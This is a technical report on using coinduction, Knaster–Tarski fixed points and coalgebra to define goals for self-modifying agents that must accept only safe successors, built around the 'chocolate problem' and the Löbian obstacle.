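# Specifying agents whose goals refer to their own future successors

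## The problem of a goal that mentions one's successors

A self-modifying agent is a program that can rewrite its own code or hand its work over to another program. Its successor is the program it accepts as its replacement, whether an edited version of itself or a new one. A goal meant to keep such an agent safe has to mention successors, because an agent that behaves safely itself could still hand over to a dangerous program. The natural wording is "behave safely, and accept only successors that do the same", where "the same" covers the whole instruction, including the part about successors. The goal therefore refers to itself, and the line of successors it describes may never end.

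Two groups of researchers have encountered definitions of this kind. Computer scientists who study the meaning of programs had to describe software that runs forever, so they developed coinduction (a way of defining unending behaviour and proving things about it) and coalgebra (a way of modelling a system by its current output and the state it may enter next). AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, asked how an agent could trust a successor by proving it safe, and found that Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, was an obstacle. It is an open question whether coinduction and coalgebra help with the alignment researchers' problem, and a very small example shows most of the difficulty.

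### The chocolate problem

The pseudonymous writer cousin_it posed the example in 2017, in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. (A design "tiles" if an agent approves successors built on that same design, so that it can repeat without end, as tiles repeat across a floor.) A program X faces one of two questions:

1. Does it want some chocolate?
2. Will it take program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor?

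X should accept chocolate, and so should every program that X accepts, every program that those programs accept, and so on. cousin_it calls such a program a winner; this report uses the term "good program". Chocolate stands for whatever safe behaviour one cares about. So that limits on computing power don't matter, cousin_it also gives X an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, proves a given sentence.

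Good programs are easy to write. cousin_it lists three, without names, and names will help:

- The Refuser says yes to chocolate and turns down every successor.
- The Copier says yes to chocolate and accepts Y exactly when Y's source code is identical to its own.
- The Prover says yes to chocolate and accepts Y exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that Y is good.

The Refuser can never improve, and the Copier can only become the Copier. The Prover accepts far more successors. It accepts both the Refuser and the Copier, because Peano arithmetic can prove them good, but it does not accept itself, for reasons that go back to Gödel. cousin_it asks how to write something more general.

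### A definition without a first case

Put the requirement in one line:

Good(X) ⟺ X says yes to chocolate, and Good(Y) holds for every Y that X accepts.

Under this definition, the Refuser is good because it says yes to chocolate and accepts no programs. A program that says no to chocolate is not good, and neither is any program that accepts such a program. The Copier says yes and accepts only itself, so the definition reduces to "the Copier is good if and only if the Copier is good", which is true whether or not the Copier is good.

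A circular definition can have one solution, none, or many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-wellfounded Set Theory* (2008) compares the equations x = ½x + 1, x = x + 1, and x = x. Only 2 satisfies the first, so that equation defines 2 despite being circular. No number satisfies the second, and every number satisfies the third. The Copier's case is like x = x. A small change of wording would make it like x = x + 1. If a program is called contrary when it says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that are not contrary, then the Copier is contrary exactly when it isn't.

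If all of a program's lines of successors end, or if some program in one of those lines refuses chocolate, the equation for Good determines whether the program is Good. It leaves this open for every program that has an endless line of successors and no refusal in any line, and those are the programs the problem is about.

The definition lacks a base case. An inductive definition always has one. For example, zero is a natural number, and n + 1 is a natural number whenever n is, so every natural number can be reached from zero in finitely many steps. A stream, by contrast, is defined as a number followed by a stream. Read as an instruction for building streams from the bottom up, this definition produces nothing, because there is no stream to start from. A coinductive reading admits anything that keeps fitting the definition however far one unpacks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy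 gives the example of a stream s that consists of 0 followed by s itself, which unrolls to 0, 0, 0 and so on forever.

The same equation can have both readings. In *Practical Coinduction*, Kozen and Silva (2012) use the equation that defines a list as either empty or an item followed by a list. Its smallest solution contains only the finite lists, and its largest also contains the endless ones. Their motto for the difference is that an inductive proof has to supply a good reason why the property holds, while a coinductive proof needs only that "there is no good reason for it not to hold".

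Under an inductive reading, the chocolate definition counts the Refuser as good, then the programs that accept only the Refuser, then those that accept only programs already counted as good, but it never counts the Copier. An agent held to this reading would have to ensure that every line of its successors eventually ends, which is a strange demand on an agent that is supposed to keep improving. Under a coinductive reading, the Copier is good because no failure ever occurs in its line of successors. cousin_it plainly means the coinductive reading by "and so on".

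Coinductive arguments can look like cheating because they resemble induction without the base case. Kozen and Silva acknowledge the resemblance, but reply that any real obstacle would turn up in the attempt to prove the step. The chocolate problem makes their reply easy to believe. There, cousin_it counts the steps to failure. A program loses in one step if it says no to chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that says no, and so on. Every failure is a finite number of steps away, so a program with no failure at any finite distance never fails.

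James Payor returned to the problem in May 2025 in *Working through a small tiling result*, which relies on the same fact. In a footnote, Payor notes that the definition refers to itself before it is complete, and that the intended notion is "coinductive". Payor then uses finite chains instead. X is good if every program takes the chocolate in every finite chain that starts with X and in which each program accepts the next. This definition isn't circular, but it still satisfies the circular equation, because a chain from X is either X alone or X followed by a chain from some program that X accepts.

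This repair is sound for the chocolate goal. It uses the idea of coinduction without the formal machinery, and it depends on every failure showing up after finitely many successors. A goal such as "some successor eventually delivers the report" lacks that property, because however long a chain goes without a report, the next program might still deliver one.

### Code, behaviour and role

There is a second choice hidden in the wording of these goals, which is how they pick out a successor in the first place.

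The Copier accepts a successor only if its code is identical to the Copier's own. This test is trivial to run, but even the smallest edit makes a successor fail. The Copier would reject a version with one renamed variable, even though that version might answer every question as before.

X can instead judge a successor Y by its behaviour. cousin_it relays a proposal that a correspondent called Wei sent by email, in which X says yes to chocolate and accepts Y when Peano arithmetic proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X also accepts. The layout of Y's code no longer matters in itself. The drawback is that Y can accept fewer programs than X but never more, so if Y has found a better way of recognising good programs, X rejects it because of that improvement.

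The definition of Good picks out successors by role, using the phrase "every Y that X accepts", which names no particular program. Similarly, a town charter that limits the powers of "the mayor" binds people who were not born when the town adopted it. Referring to successors by role lets a goal cover programs that nobody has written yet. It also makes the definition circular, because each successor must meet the same condition, including the clause about its own successors.

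*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds some of these distinctions into its notation for an agent's policy, a rule that gives an action for each possible observation. One symbol belongs to the agent's own language and means roughly "my policy", whatever that turns out to be. The same symbol inside special quotation marks stands for the policy written out as a full table. The difference matters because an agent that has not yet worked out what it will do can still reason about "I do a". For that agent, the sentence is neither a tautology nor a contradiction, but it would have to be one or the other if it were judged against the full table.

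Demski and colleagues also define an "effective policy". They construct it by replacing each self-modifying action in a policy with a harmless imitation that looks the same from outside, and writing the results of the modification directly into the table. This removes the self-modification without changing the outward behaviour. They then assume that a policy's performance depends only on its effective version. An environment that punished agents for being written in C++ rather than Python would violate this assumption, and they regard such an environment as unfair. They need an assumption like this because an environment could otherwise punish agents for keeping their design.

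### Why the agent cannot simply look

X can settle the chocolate question by running Y and watching. It can't fully settle the question about successors this way, because that question has a different version for every program, and no amount of running would cover them all.

An agent also cannot predict exactly what a more capable successor will do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. So people who write a program that plays better than they do lose the ability to predict its exact moves, even as they grow more confident that it will win.

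Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein apply the point to successors in the technical research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If a parent agent could check what its successor would do in every scenario, it would already know all the successor's actions, and the successor would not be any smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle in 2013, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The parent must therefore approve the successor based on general statements of the form "whatever anyone asks Y, its answer will have such and such a property". Arbital states this as a rule that the notation may mention the successor's inputs, internal states and actions only inside quantifiers (the "for every" and "there exists" of logic).

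A reader of the Arbital page objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program by hand on paper and so predict every move. The objection is right, and it shows that the principle concerns what an agent can work out in the time it has. With enough time, a parent could in theory follow a successor that is merely faster. More time does not help much with the chocolate problem, because both the questions and the line of successors are endless.

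The principle also rules out some trivial solutions. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses its entire policy in a single calculation never strictly prefers to modify itself, but they acknowledge that the result is not very satisfying. Such an agent decides everything at once, so there is no later decision-maker for the earlier one to trust.

### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

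Formal proof is the obvious tool for an agent that must reason about successors in general terms and be very sure of its conclusions, which is why Fallenstein and Soares chose it. In the abstract of their 2015 report, reproduced in MIRI's *New report*, they concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but call proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. However, two theorems limit what can be proved about proofs.

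Let T be a consistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic, that is strong enough to do arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. T ⊢ A means that T proves A. We can code T's proofs as numbers, so a sentence in T's own language can express "T proves A". We write that sentence as □A. Let ⊥ be a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that T does not prove its own consistency:

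T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if A is provable, then A", it already proves A:

if T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

T can also prove a version of this about itself, T ⊢ □(□A → A) → □A.

Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, and Leon Henkin asked whether one that asserts its own provability is provable. Löb's theorem answered the question by showing that T proves such a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains why the theorem is surprising. Everything Peano arithmetic proves is true of the natural numbers, so "if A is provable, then A" is true for every A, yet Peano arithmetic can prove this only in the trivial case where it already proves A. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which A is ⊥, since □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

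An agent that relies on proofs would like to say "if my theory proves that Y is good, then Y is good", which has the form □A → A. MIRI's agenda describes the reasoning we would want to allow, which is that the successor reasons much as I do, my reasoning is sound, and so its reasoning is sound too. This requires □A → A, which T cannot prove in general. Alignment researchers call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, and it is why the Prover rejects an exact copy of itself.

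### What would count as success

A goal about successors should first be stated so that it has one clear meaning. The Copier showed that a definition can look complete and still leave the interesting cases undecided. A reader of *Working through a small tiling result* objected that if an equation has many solutions, an agent built on one of them may trust its own copies and distrust agents built on another. The reader withdrew this objection to the equation in dispute, in which goodness appears only inside a statement about provability, but the objection still applies to the plain definition of Good until someone specifies which solution they mean.

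There should also be a proof rule for drawing conclusions about an endless line of successors from a finite amount of checking. People use induction without justifying it each time, but Kozen and Silva complain that many published coinductive proofs still re-argue the principle of coinduction. They want a rule that one can simply apply.

The agent also needs a test it can run. The chocolate problem is unrealistic here, because no actual computer can decide in general whether Peano arithmetic proves a given sentence. One way around this is to require a successor to supply a proof. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin notes that programs able to inspect and modify themselves have long been hard to analyze in advance, and proposes that each modification carry a proof. Checking a supplied proof is routine, while searching for one may never finish.

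Finally, the test has to accept real improvements. Payor asks for a program that accepts "a broad range of successors". Without that requirement the problem is trivial, because a rule that refuses every successor has a clear meaning, a one-line proof and an instant test.

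## Defining a safe line of successors by coinduction

The circular definition of Good has many solutions, so anyone who uses it has to pick one. The usual way is to rewrite the definition as an operation on sets of programs. A theorem about such operations guarantees that a largest solution exists, and its proof gives a rule for showing that a program belongs to that solution.

Let All be the set of all programs. For any set S of programs, define

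Φ(S) = the set of programs that say yes to chocolate and accept only members of S.

A program that runs forever without answering counts as neither saying yes nor accepting any successor. One can think of S as a provisional list of trusted programs, and of Φ(S) as the set of programs that would deserve trust if that list were right. If S is empty, Φ(S) contains the programs that say yes and accept no successors, such as the Refuser. If S is All, Φ(S) contains every program that says yes, whichever successors it accepts.

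A set S is a fixed point of Φ when applying Φ leaves it unchanged, so that S = Φ(S). This equation is the circular definition with "X is in S" in place of "X is good", so the sets that satisfy the definition are the fixed points of Φ.

### The largest solution

Φ is monotone, meaning that adding programs to the list never removes any from the set of trusted programs. If S ⊆ T (every member of S is also in T), then Φ(S) ⊆ Φ(T), because a program that accepts only members of S also accepts only members of T. A contrary program is defined as one that accepts only programs that are not contrary. This definition isn't monotone, because adding a program to the list of contrary programs disqualifies any program that accepts it.

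Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski proved in 1927 that every monotone operation on the subsets of a set has at least one fixed point. Tarski extended this to any complete lattice in 1939 and published the result in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (1955). A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which every group of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Sets of programs form one, with unions as the least upper bounds and intersections as the greatest lower bounds. Tarski also showed that the fixed points themselves form a complete lattice, so there is always a largest and a smallest fixed point.

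The proof is short. Call S an invariant if S ⊆ Φ(S), which means that every member of S says yes and accepts only members of S. ("Invariant" is the word that Hasuo, Cho and colleagues (2013), in *Coinductive Predicates and Final Sequences in a Fibration*, use; other authors write "post-fixed point" or "consistent set".) Let G be the union of all invariants. Sangiorgi (2012), in *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction*, proves in two steps that G is a fixed point:

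1. Let S be any invariant. Since S ⊆ G, monotonicity gives Φ(S) ⊆ Φ(G), and since S ⊆ Φ(S), it follows that S ⊆ Φ(G). This holds for every invariant, so it holds for their union: G ⊆ Φ(G).
2. Applying Φ to both sides gives Φ(G) ⊆ Φ(Φ(G)). So Φ(G) is an invariant too, and therefore Φ(G) ⊆ G.

Together these give G = Φ(G). Every other fixed point is an invariant and therefore lies inside G, so G is the greatest fixed point, νΦ. We define Good as νΦ.

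### What the smaller solutions leave out

The least fixed point, μΦ, corresponds to the inductive reading of the definition. It is the intersection of all sets S with Φ(S) ⊆ S, by the same theorem with the inclusions reversed. To show that the Copier isn't in μΦ, let S be the set of all programs except the Copier. The Copier accepts itself, and it is outside S, so it isn't in Φ(S). Hence Φ(S) ⊆ S, so μΦ is a subset of S and doesn't contain the Copier. The same argument applies to any program that would accept an exact copy of itself, so μΦ excludes all such programs, however well they behave.

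Leroy (2019) gives a similar example with numbers in *Sisyphus happy*, a lecture at the Collège de France. The rule is that a number is either zero or one more than a number. The least fixed point contains only the ordinary whole numbers. The greatest also contains an infinite number ω that is one more than itself, which is included for the same reason as the Copier, because the set {ω} fits the rule.

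There are also fixed points between μΦ and νΦ. Adding different comments to the Copier's code gives infinitely many copiers, each of which accepts only its own exact code. For any selection of these copiers, if a set contains all the selected ones and none of the others, so does its image under Φ. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, applied to those sets alone, therefore gives a fixed point among them. An agent built on such a fixed point would trust one copier and distrust another that differs only in a comment. The greatest fixed point contains all the copiers.

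### The coinduction rule

The description of νΦ as a union of invariants provides the proof rule:

If S ⊆ Φ(S), then S ⊆ νΦ.

*Proof.* νΦ is the union of all sets T with T ⊆ Φ(T).
S is one of those sets, so S ⊆ νΦ.

To prove a program good, then, one finds a set S that contains it and checks that every member of S says yes and accepts only members of S. The check looks one handover ahead and no further. Here it is for the two simplest programs:

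- **The Refuser.** Take S = {Refuser}. The Refuser says yes. It accepts nobody, so it accepts nobody outside S. Hence S ⊆ Φ(S), and the Refuser is good.
- **The Copier.** Take S = {Copier}. The Copier says yes. The only program it accepts is the Copier, which is in S. Hence S ⊆ Φ(S), and the Copier is good.

The rule can settle the Copier's case, which the circular definition left open, because it starts from a choice of S instead of from the thing to be proved.

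S may need to contain more than the program in question. Suppose that V₀ outputs yes and accepts only V₁, which has the same code except for a higher version number, that V₁ accepts only V₂, and so on forever. The set {V₀} fails the check because V₀ accepts a program outside it. The infinite set {V₀, V₁, V₂, …} passes, and to check it, it is enough to show that for every n, Vₙ outputs yes and accepts only Vₙ₊₁. Sangiorgi makes the same point with a small diagram of states and arrows, where the task is to prove that a state has an endless path. A set of two states is enough. A set of four also works but takes more checking, and some other sets fail even though the path exists. A failed check therefore shows only that this choice of S doesn't work, and the program may still be good.

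Basold (2019), in *Coinduction in Flow*, regards this as the rule's practical weakness. One form of the rule, known as Park's rule, is expressive enough for a complete proof system for the modal μ-calculus, an important logic of programs. But the statement one wants to prove is often not an invariant, so one must guess a suitable invariant before starting the proof. Basold prefers to build the proof step by step. The Refuser and the Copier require no guessing, but a program that accepts many different successors may need an S that is hard to describe.

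### Striking programs out

The union of all invariants is an awkward thing to compute, not least because νΦ is itself one of the invariants in the union. Hasuo and colleagues call the proof "highly nonconstructive". A more concrete approach is to start with every program and strike out the ones that fail:

- Φ(All) contains the programs that say yes.
- Φ(Φ(All)), or Φ²(All), contains the programs that say yes and accept only programs that say yes.
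- Φ³(All) contains the programs that say yes and accept only members of Φ²(All).

Each set lies inside the one before. Φⁿ(All) is the set of programs that cannot lose in n steps or fewer, using the count of steps to failure that cousin_it introduced in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. For n = 1, this follows from the definition of losing in one step. After that, a program can lose in n + 1 steps only by accepting one that loses in n, and Φ removes exactly the programs that accept one already removed.

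A reader of the post took "steps" to mean steps of computation and proposed a program Y that runs X to the end and then refuses chocolate. Y would always take longer than X to lose, yet it still loses. cousin_it answered that steps are counted along the line of successors, not in computing time, so Y loses in one step because it refuses chocolate itself.

No finite number of rounds finishes the job. Let L₁ refuse chocolate, let L₂ say yes and accept only L₁, let L₃ say yes and accept only L₂, and so on. Then Lₙ survives until round n, so every round strikes out at least one new program. The natural candidate for νΦ is the set I of programs that survive every round:

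I = Φ(All) ∩ Φ²(All) ∩ Φ³(All) ∩ …

For the chocolate problem, I is exactly νΦ, and the proof has two halves.

*Every good program survives.* Since νΦ ⊆ All, applying Φ to both sides n times gives Φⁿ(νΦ) ⊆ Φⁿ(All). Because νΦ is a fixed point, Φⁿ(νΦ) = νΦ. So νΦ lies inside every Φⁿ(All), and therefore inside I.

*Every survivor is good.* X accepts only members of I exactly when, for every n, X accepts only members of Φⁿ(All). Both phrasings amount to "for every successor and every n", and the order of two "for every"s makes no difference. So Φ of the intersection is the intersection of the Φs:

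Φ(I) = Φ²(All) ∩ Φ³(All) ∩ Φ⁴(All) ∩ … = I.

Leaving out Φ(All) changes nothing, because the other sets already lie inside it. So I is a fixed point, and every fixed point lies inside νΦ.

This justifies the finite chains that James Payor used in *Working through a small tiling result*. A program is in Φⁿ(All) exactly when every chain of at most n programs that starts with it, where each program accepts the next, contains only programs that output yes. A program is in I, which equals νΦ, exactly when it passes this test for every finite n. The equivalence holds even for programs that accept infinitely many successors.

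### A goal that finite chains get wrong

The proof depended on the words "accept only". The general result, which Rot (2018) presents as Kleene's fixed point theorem in *Coalgebra, lecture 13*, requires the operator to preserve the intersection of every shrinking sequence of sets. Rot warns that the method can fail otherwise. Leroy's slides describe νF for any monotone F as the limit of the sequence A, F(A), F(F(A)) and so on. If that sequence has just one term for each whole number, the description also needs Rot's condition.

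One reasonable goal breaks the condition. The Refuser counts as good although it brings the line to an end, and a designer might want an agent that can always be followed by another acceptable one. Define

Ψ(S) = the set of programs that say yes to chocolate and accept at least one member of S.

Ψ is monotone, so νΨ exists. It contains the programs that can begin an endless line in which each program accepts its successor, provided that someone picks a suitable successor at each handover. By the same coinduction rule as before, the Copier is in νΨ because {Copier} ⊆ Ψ({Copier}). The Refuser is not in νΨ because it accepts no successor.

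Some programs have a built-in limit on handovers. Countdown-0 says yes and accepts no successor. Countdown-1 says yes and accepts only Countdown-0, Countdown-2 says yes and accepts only Countdown-1, and so on. The Launcher says yes and accepts every Countdown program. All of these programs are easy to write, and all are good in the sense of νΦ, since no program in any of their lines refuses chocolate.

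The Launcher can begin a line of successors of any finite length, but not an endless one. Choosing Countdown-999 as its successor gives a line of a thousand handovers, and starting from a higher countdown gives a longer line. The Launcher therefore remains after every finite round of striking out. But whichever program takes over from it has a fixed number of handovers left, so every line eventually stops, and the Launcher isn't in νΨ. Hasuo and colleagues use an example with the same structure, a starting point with a separate path of each finite length leading out of it.

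The step that swaps the order of "for every" and "some" fails. For every n, the Launcher accepts some program that can keep going for n more handovers, but it accepts no single program that can do so for every n.

This problem doesn't arise if a program accepts only finitely many successors. Suppose it accepts ten, and for every n at least one of them can manage n more handovers. Then one of the ten must work for infinitely many values of n. Since a successor that can manage a million handovers can also manage any smaller number, that one works for every n. Hasuo and colleagues report the corresponding result for a whole family of coinductive definitions, namely that finite branching makes the ordinary sequence of approximations sufficient. The result is of little use to an agent that judges successors by reading their code, because a rule that ignores comments and accepts one program also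 accepts the infinitely many programs that differ from it only in their comments.

The other remedy is to keep removing programs after infinitely many rounds. Let J be the set of programs that survive every finite round for Ψ. No Countdown program is in J, so the Launcher accepts no member of J, and one more application of Ψ removes the Launcher. A program that accepts only the Launcher is removed one round later. Cousot and Cousot (1979) proved in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems* that rounds of this kind, numbered by ordinals (which continue the whole numbers past infinity), reach a fixed point for any monotone operator on a complete lattice. Starting from All, they reach the greatest fixed point.

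Researchers are still studying how many rounds a definition needs. In *The Limit of Recursion in State-based Systems*, Afshari, Barlucchi and Leigh (2025) studied a large class of definitions that use least fixed points, where the rounds add states instead of removing them. They proved that if some countable number of rounds is enough in every countable system, then a number below ω² is enough, where ω² is reached by counting through the whole numbers infinitely many times. Their proof repairs an earlier one by two of them that contained two critical errors. The availability goal has no countable bound, since for any countable round one can construct a system in which some state survives beyond it.

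A designer can get most of what Ψ was meant to provide, without these complications, by requiring a program to say yes, to accept at least one program, and to accept only members of S. The requirement to accept at least one program no longer depends on S, so the operator preserves intersections and finite chains are enough again. The Launcher now fails in the second round because it accepts Countdown-0, which accepts no program. The drawback is that no program may accept the Refuser or anything else that might end the line.

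For goals about successors, coinduction can therefore give a different result from an argument about finite chains. The two approaches agree for Φ, but for Ψ, finite chains admit a program that doesn't meet the goal, while the greatest fixed point and its proof rule remain correct.

### Telling which programs are good

νΦ is a definite set, but an agent that has just received Y's source code still has to find out whether Y is in it. If the agent chooses from a finite catalogue of programs that accept only one another, striking out is a usable procedure. Rot writes it as a three-line loop that starts with everything, applies the operator, and stops when nothing changes. A finite catalogue can shrink only finitely often, so the loop has to stop.

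No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it is good. For any computation M, we can write a program X that says yes to chocolate and accepts Y exactly when Y is a chocolate-refusing program with a number n written in its code and M halts within n steps. X is easy to run, because it only has to simulate M for n steps. If M never halts, X accepts nobody and is good. If M halts, X accepts a program that refuses chocolate, so X is not good. A procedure that could always tell whether X is good would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. cousin_it's oracle doesn't help, because the same construction works when M can consult the oracle too.

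If all the programs involved always answer, an agent can examine longer and longer chains of successors and will eventually find the refusal if Y is bad, but the search never ends if Y is good. Sangiorgi lists this asymmetry among the contrasts between induction and coinduction: inductive definitions go with sets whose members a search can confirm, and coinductive definitions with sets whose non-members a search can expose. An agent deciding whether to hand over control would much prefer a search that could confirm a good Y, even if it could not expose a bad one.

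However, the agent can use a test that recognises only some good programs, as long as the test never accepts a bad one. Since νΦ = Φ(νΦ), any program that outputs yes and accepts only good programs is itself good, no matter how many good programs it rejects.

No such test is the best possible. Suppose that X is good and always returns an answer. X cannot accept all the good programs, because Turing's result rules out such a procedure. So X rejects some good program Z. A program that returns yes for chocolate and accepts Z along with everything X accepts is also good, and it accepts more than X does.

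## Modelling a self-modifying agent as a coalgebra

The operator Φ combines a description of what programs do with a statement of what the goal requires of them. Coalgebra separates the two. It describes each program by its output and what may come next, and one can then state any number of goals about that description.

### A machine with an output and a next state

Take a machine that shows a symbol from a fixed set A and then moves to another state. Peressotti (2017), in *Coalgebraic semantics of self-referential behaviours*, calls this a stream system. It has a set X of states, a function o that gives each state its output, and a function t that gives each state its next state. The two functions combine into one map:

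c: X → A × X, where c(x) = (o(x), t(x)).

The operation F sends each set X to the set A × X, and each function f: X → Y to the function from A × X to A × Y that maps (a, x) to (a, f(x)). F is a functor because it acts on both sets and functions in this way and preserves identity functions and composition. A coalgebra for F is a set X together with a map c: X → F(X). Different functors give different kinds of machine.

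A homomorphism from one machine to another is a function between their states that preserves outputs and next states. In symbols, if the machines are c: X → F(X) and d: Y → F(Y), then F(f)(c(x)) = d(f(x)) for every x. For example, suppose a machine cycles through four states with outputs yes, no, yes, no. The homomorphism from this machine to a two-state machine that alternates between yes and no merges states 1 and 3, and states 2 and 4. An observer who sees only the outputs cannot tell the merged states apart.

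A final coalgebra is one into which every coalgebra of the same type has exactly one homomorphism. For stream systems it is the set of all infinite streams of symbols from A. The output of a stream is its first symbol, and its next state is the rest of the stream. If h is a homomorphism into this coalgebra, then h(x) must begin with o(x) and continue with h(t(x)). This fixes every symbol, so h(x) can only be the stream

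o(x), o(t(x)), o(t(t(x))), …

That stream is the behaviour of x. Because h always exists, one can define an infinite stream by describing a small machine that produces it. The uniqueness of h implies that any two states have the same behaviour if some homomorphism maps them to the same state.

By Lambek's lemma, the map of a final coalgebra is always a bijection. So if Z is the final coalgebra for F, then Z ≅ F(Z), meaning the elements of Z and F(Z) match one to one. This is obvious for streams, since a stream is a symbol followed by another stream, but it causes problems for agents.

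### The chocolate programs as a coalgebra

A chocolate program gives an answer and has a set of possible successors instead of a single next state. Let 2 be the set {yes, no}, counting a program that never answers as a no, and let P(X) be the set of all subsets of X. The chocolate programs form the coalgebra

c: All → 2 × P(All), where c(X) = (X's answer to chocolate, the set of programs X accepts).

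For example, c(Refuser) = (yes, ∅) and c(Copier) = (yes, {Copier}). The operator Φ includes X in Φ(S) exactly when c(X) consists of yes and a subset of S. The availability goal Ψ uses the same map c with a different condition on the accepted set.

A homomorphism h between systems of this type preserves answers, and the programs that h(X) accepts are exactly the images of the programs that X accepts. Suppose each of the programs V₀, V₁, V₂, … outputs yes and accepts only the next version. The map that sends them all to the Copier is a homomorphism, because the Copier also outputs yes and accepts only itself, which is the image of the next version. An endless series of upgrades that change only the version number therefore has the same behaviour as a program that never changes.

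This type has no final coalgebra. By Lambek's lemma, a final coalgebra Z would satisfy Z ≅ 2 × P(Z), but Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members.

The way out is to allow only countable sets of successors. This excludes no programs, because source code is a finite text and there are only countably many finite texts. Let P_c(X) be the set of countable subsets of X. Goncharov, Peressotti and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Higher-Order Bialgebraic Denotational Semantics*, quote a general criterion that settles this case. For functors on sets, it has two conditions:

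- The functor turns one-to-one functions into one-to-one functions. 2 × P_c(X) does, because distinct subsets have distinct images under a one-to-one function.
- For some suitable length α, when sets grow in a chain of length α, applying the functor to their union gives nothing that was not already there at some earlier stage. Let α be ω₁, the first uncountable ordinal. Each member of a countable subset of the union appears at some stage before ω₁, and countably many such stages always have an upper bound before ω₁. So the whole subset already lies inside one set of the chain.

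Both conditions hold, so a final coalgebra exists. The construction that comes with the criterion starts from a one-element set and applies the functor repeatedly. Stage n records behaviour to a depth of n handovers, and the construction may have to continue past all the finite stages.

The Launcher, which accepts every Countdown program, shows why. Let the Open Launcher be the same except that it also accepts the Copier. To depth n, the Copier looks like Countdown-n, which the Launcher already accepts. The two launchers therefore look the same to every finite depth, even though only the Open Launcher can begin an endless line of successors.

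The final coalgebra also discards information that matters to a designer, because the type records which behaviours may come next but not which candidate's code led to them. For example, the Copier and a twin that differs from it only in a comment reject each other, but they have the same behaviour, "say yes and accept only this same behaviour". A model needs inputs to record which candidate's code led to which behaviour.

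### Transducers

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give a fuller model that includes inputs and chance. They want to know when a system's outward behaviour alone justifies treating it as if it were pursuing a goal.

Let I be a finite set of inputs and O a finite set of outputs. A transducer from I to O is a pair (p, t):

- p is a probability distribution over O;
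- t is a function that takes an input i and an output o with p(o) > 0, and returns a transducer from I to O.

The transducer first produces an output at random according to p, then receives an input and becomes the transducer t(i, o). Its reply to an input is therefore its next output. The definition has no base case, and McGregor and colleagues read it coinductively, which makes the transducers the elements of a final coalgebra. They define t(i, o) only for outputs with nonzero probability, because it describes the future given that o has happened.

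They call the step from (p, t) to t(i, o) evolution. They also prove that a transducer is equivalent to a consistent rule that gives the probability of each finite output sequence for each input sequence. The rule must not let any output depend on later inputs. Under this translation, evolution is ordinary conditioning on the inputs and outputs so far.

Mixtures show the connection with Bayes' theorem. Suppose a parent has handed over to one of two programs and doesn't know which. At every step, whatever the input, the Steady program outputs yes with probability 0.9 and the Wavering program does so with probability 0.5. The parent gives each a weight of ½. The mixture is itself a transducer, and its first output is yes with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7.

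McGregor and colleagues define how a mixture evolves. If the transducers πₖ have weights αₖ, then after output o the new weight of πₖ is

αₖ pₖ(o) / (α₁ p₁(o) + α₂ p₂(o) + …),

and each πₖ evolves in its own way. After a yes, the weight of the Steady program is 0.45 / 0.7, or about 0.643. After a no it is 0.05 / 0.3, or about 0.167.

| Outputs so far | Weight of Steady | Weight of Wavering | Chance that the next output is yes |
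|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| yes | 0.643 | 0.357 | 0.757 |
| yes, yes | 0.764 | 0.236 | 0.806 |
| no | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.567 |

The formula is Bayes' theorem, with the old weights as the prior and the new ones as the posterior. The input doesn't affect the weights because each output comes before the input of the same step. The mixture of the two programs changes at every step because each output is evidence about which program is running, although the programs themselves stay the same.

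The model can also represent a handover, through an operation called splicing. McGregor and colleagues define the splice of π with π′ along a particular history as the transducer that behaves like π unless that exact history occurs, after which it behaves like π′. If π′ takes over as if it had been running throughout that history, splicing two deterministic transducers always gives another deterministic one. But the class of transducers that may flip at most one coin in their lifetime is not closed under splicing, because one that has already used its flip can hand over to one that has not, and the spliced transducer then flips twice. Similarly, a line of successors can exceed a designer's limit on total risk even if each program would stay within that limit on its own.

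McGregor and colleagues use transducers mainly to study which behaviour is optimal for which goal. A transducer is limited as a model of self-modification because it contains no code. A program that rewrites itself after the tenth question behaves the same as one that contained both modes from the start, so the same transducer describes both. This suits goals that concern only outward behaviour, and it resembles the "effective policy" of Demski and colleagues. But an instruction about which successors to accept needs candidates as inputs, and the input set I is finite, so it cannot contain every possible program. One could feed in a candidate's source code one character at a time, but the agent would then be judging text.

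### Agents as inputs to agents

Now suppose that an agent judges candidates by their behaviour alone. Its own behaviour consists of an answer to chocolate and a verdict on every possible behaviour. If X is the set of all behaviours, it should satisfy

X ≅ 2 × (X → 2),

where X → 2 is the set of all functions from X to {yes, no}. No set satisfies this. Suppose that one did. Consider the behaviour that says yes to chocolate and accepts a behaviour exactly when that behaviour rejects itself. It gives an answer and a verdict on every member of X, so it must itself be a member of X. But then it accepts itself exactly when it rejects itself. This is Cantor's argument again, applied to agents.

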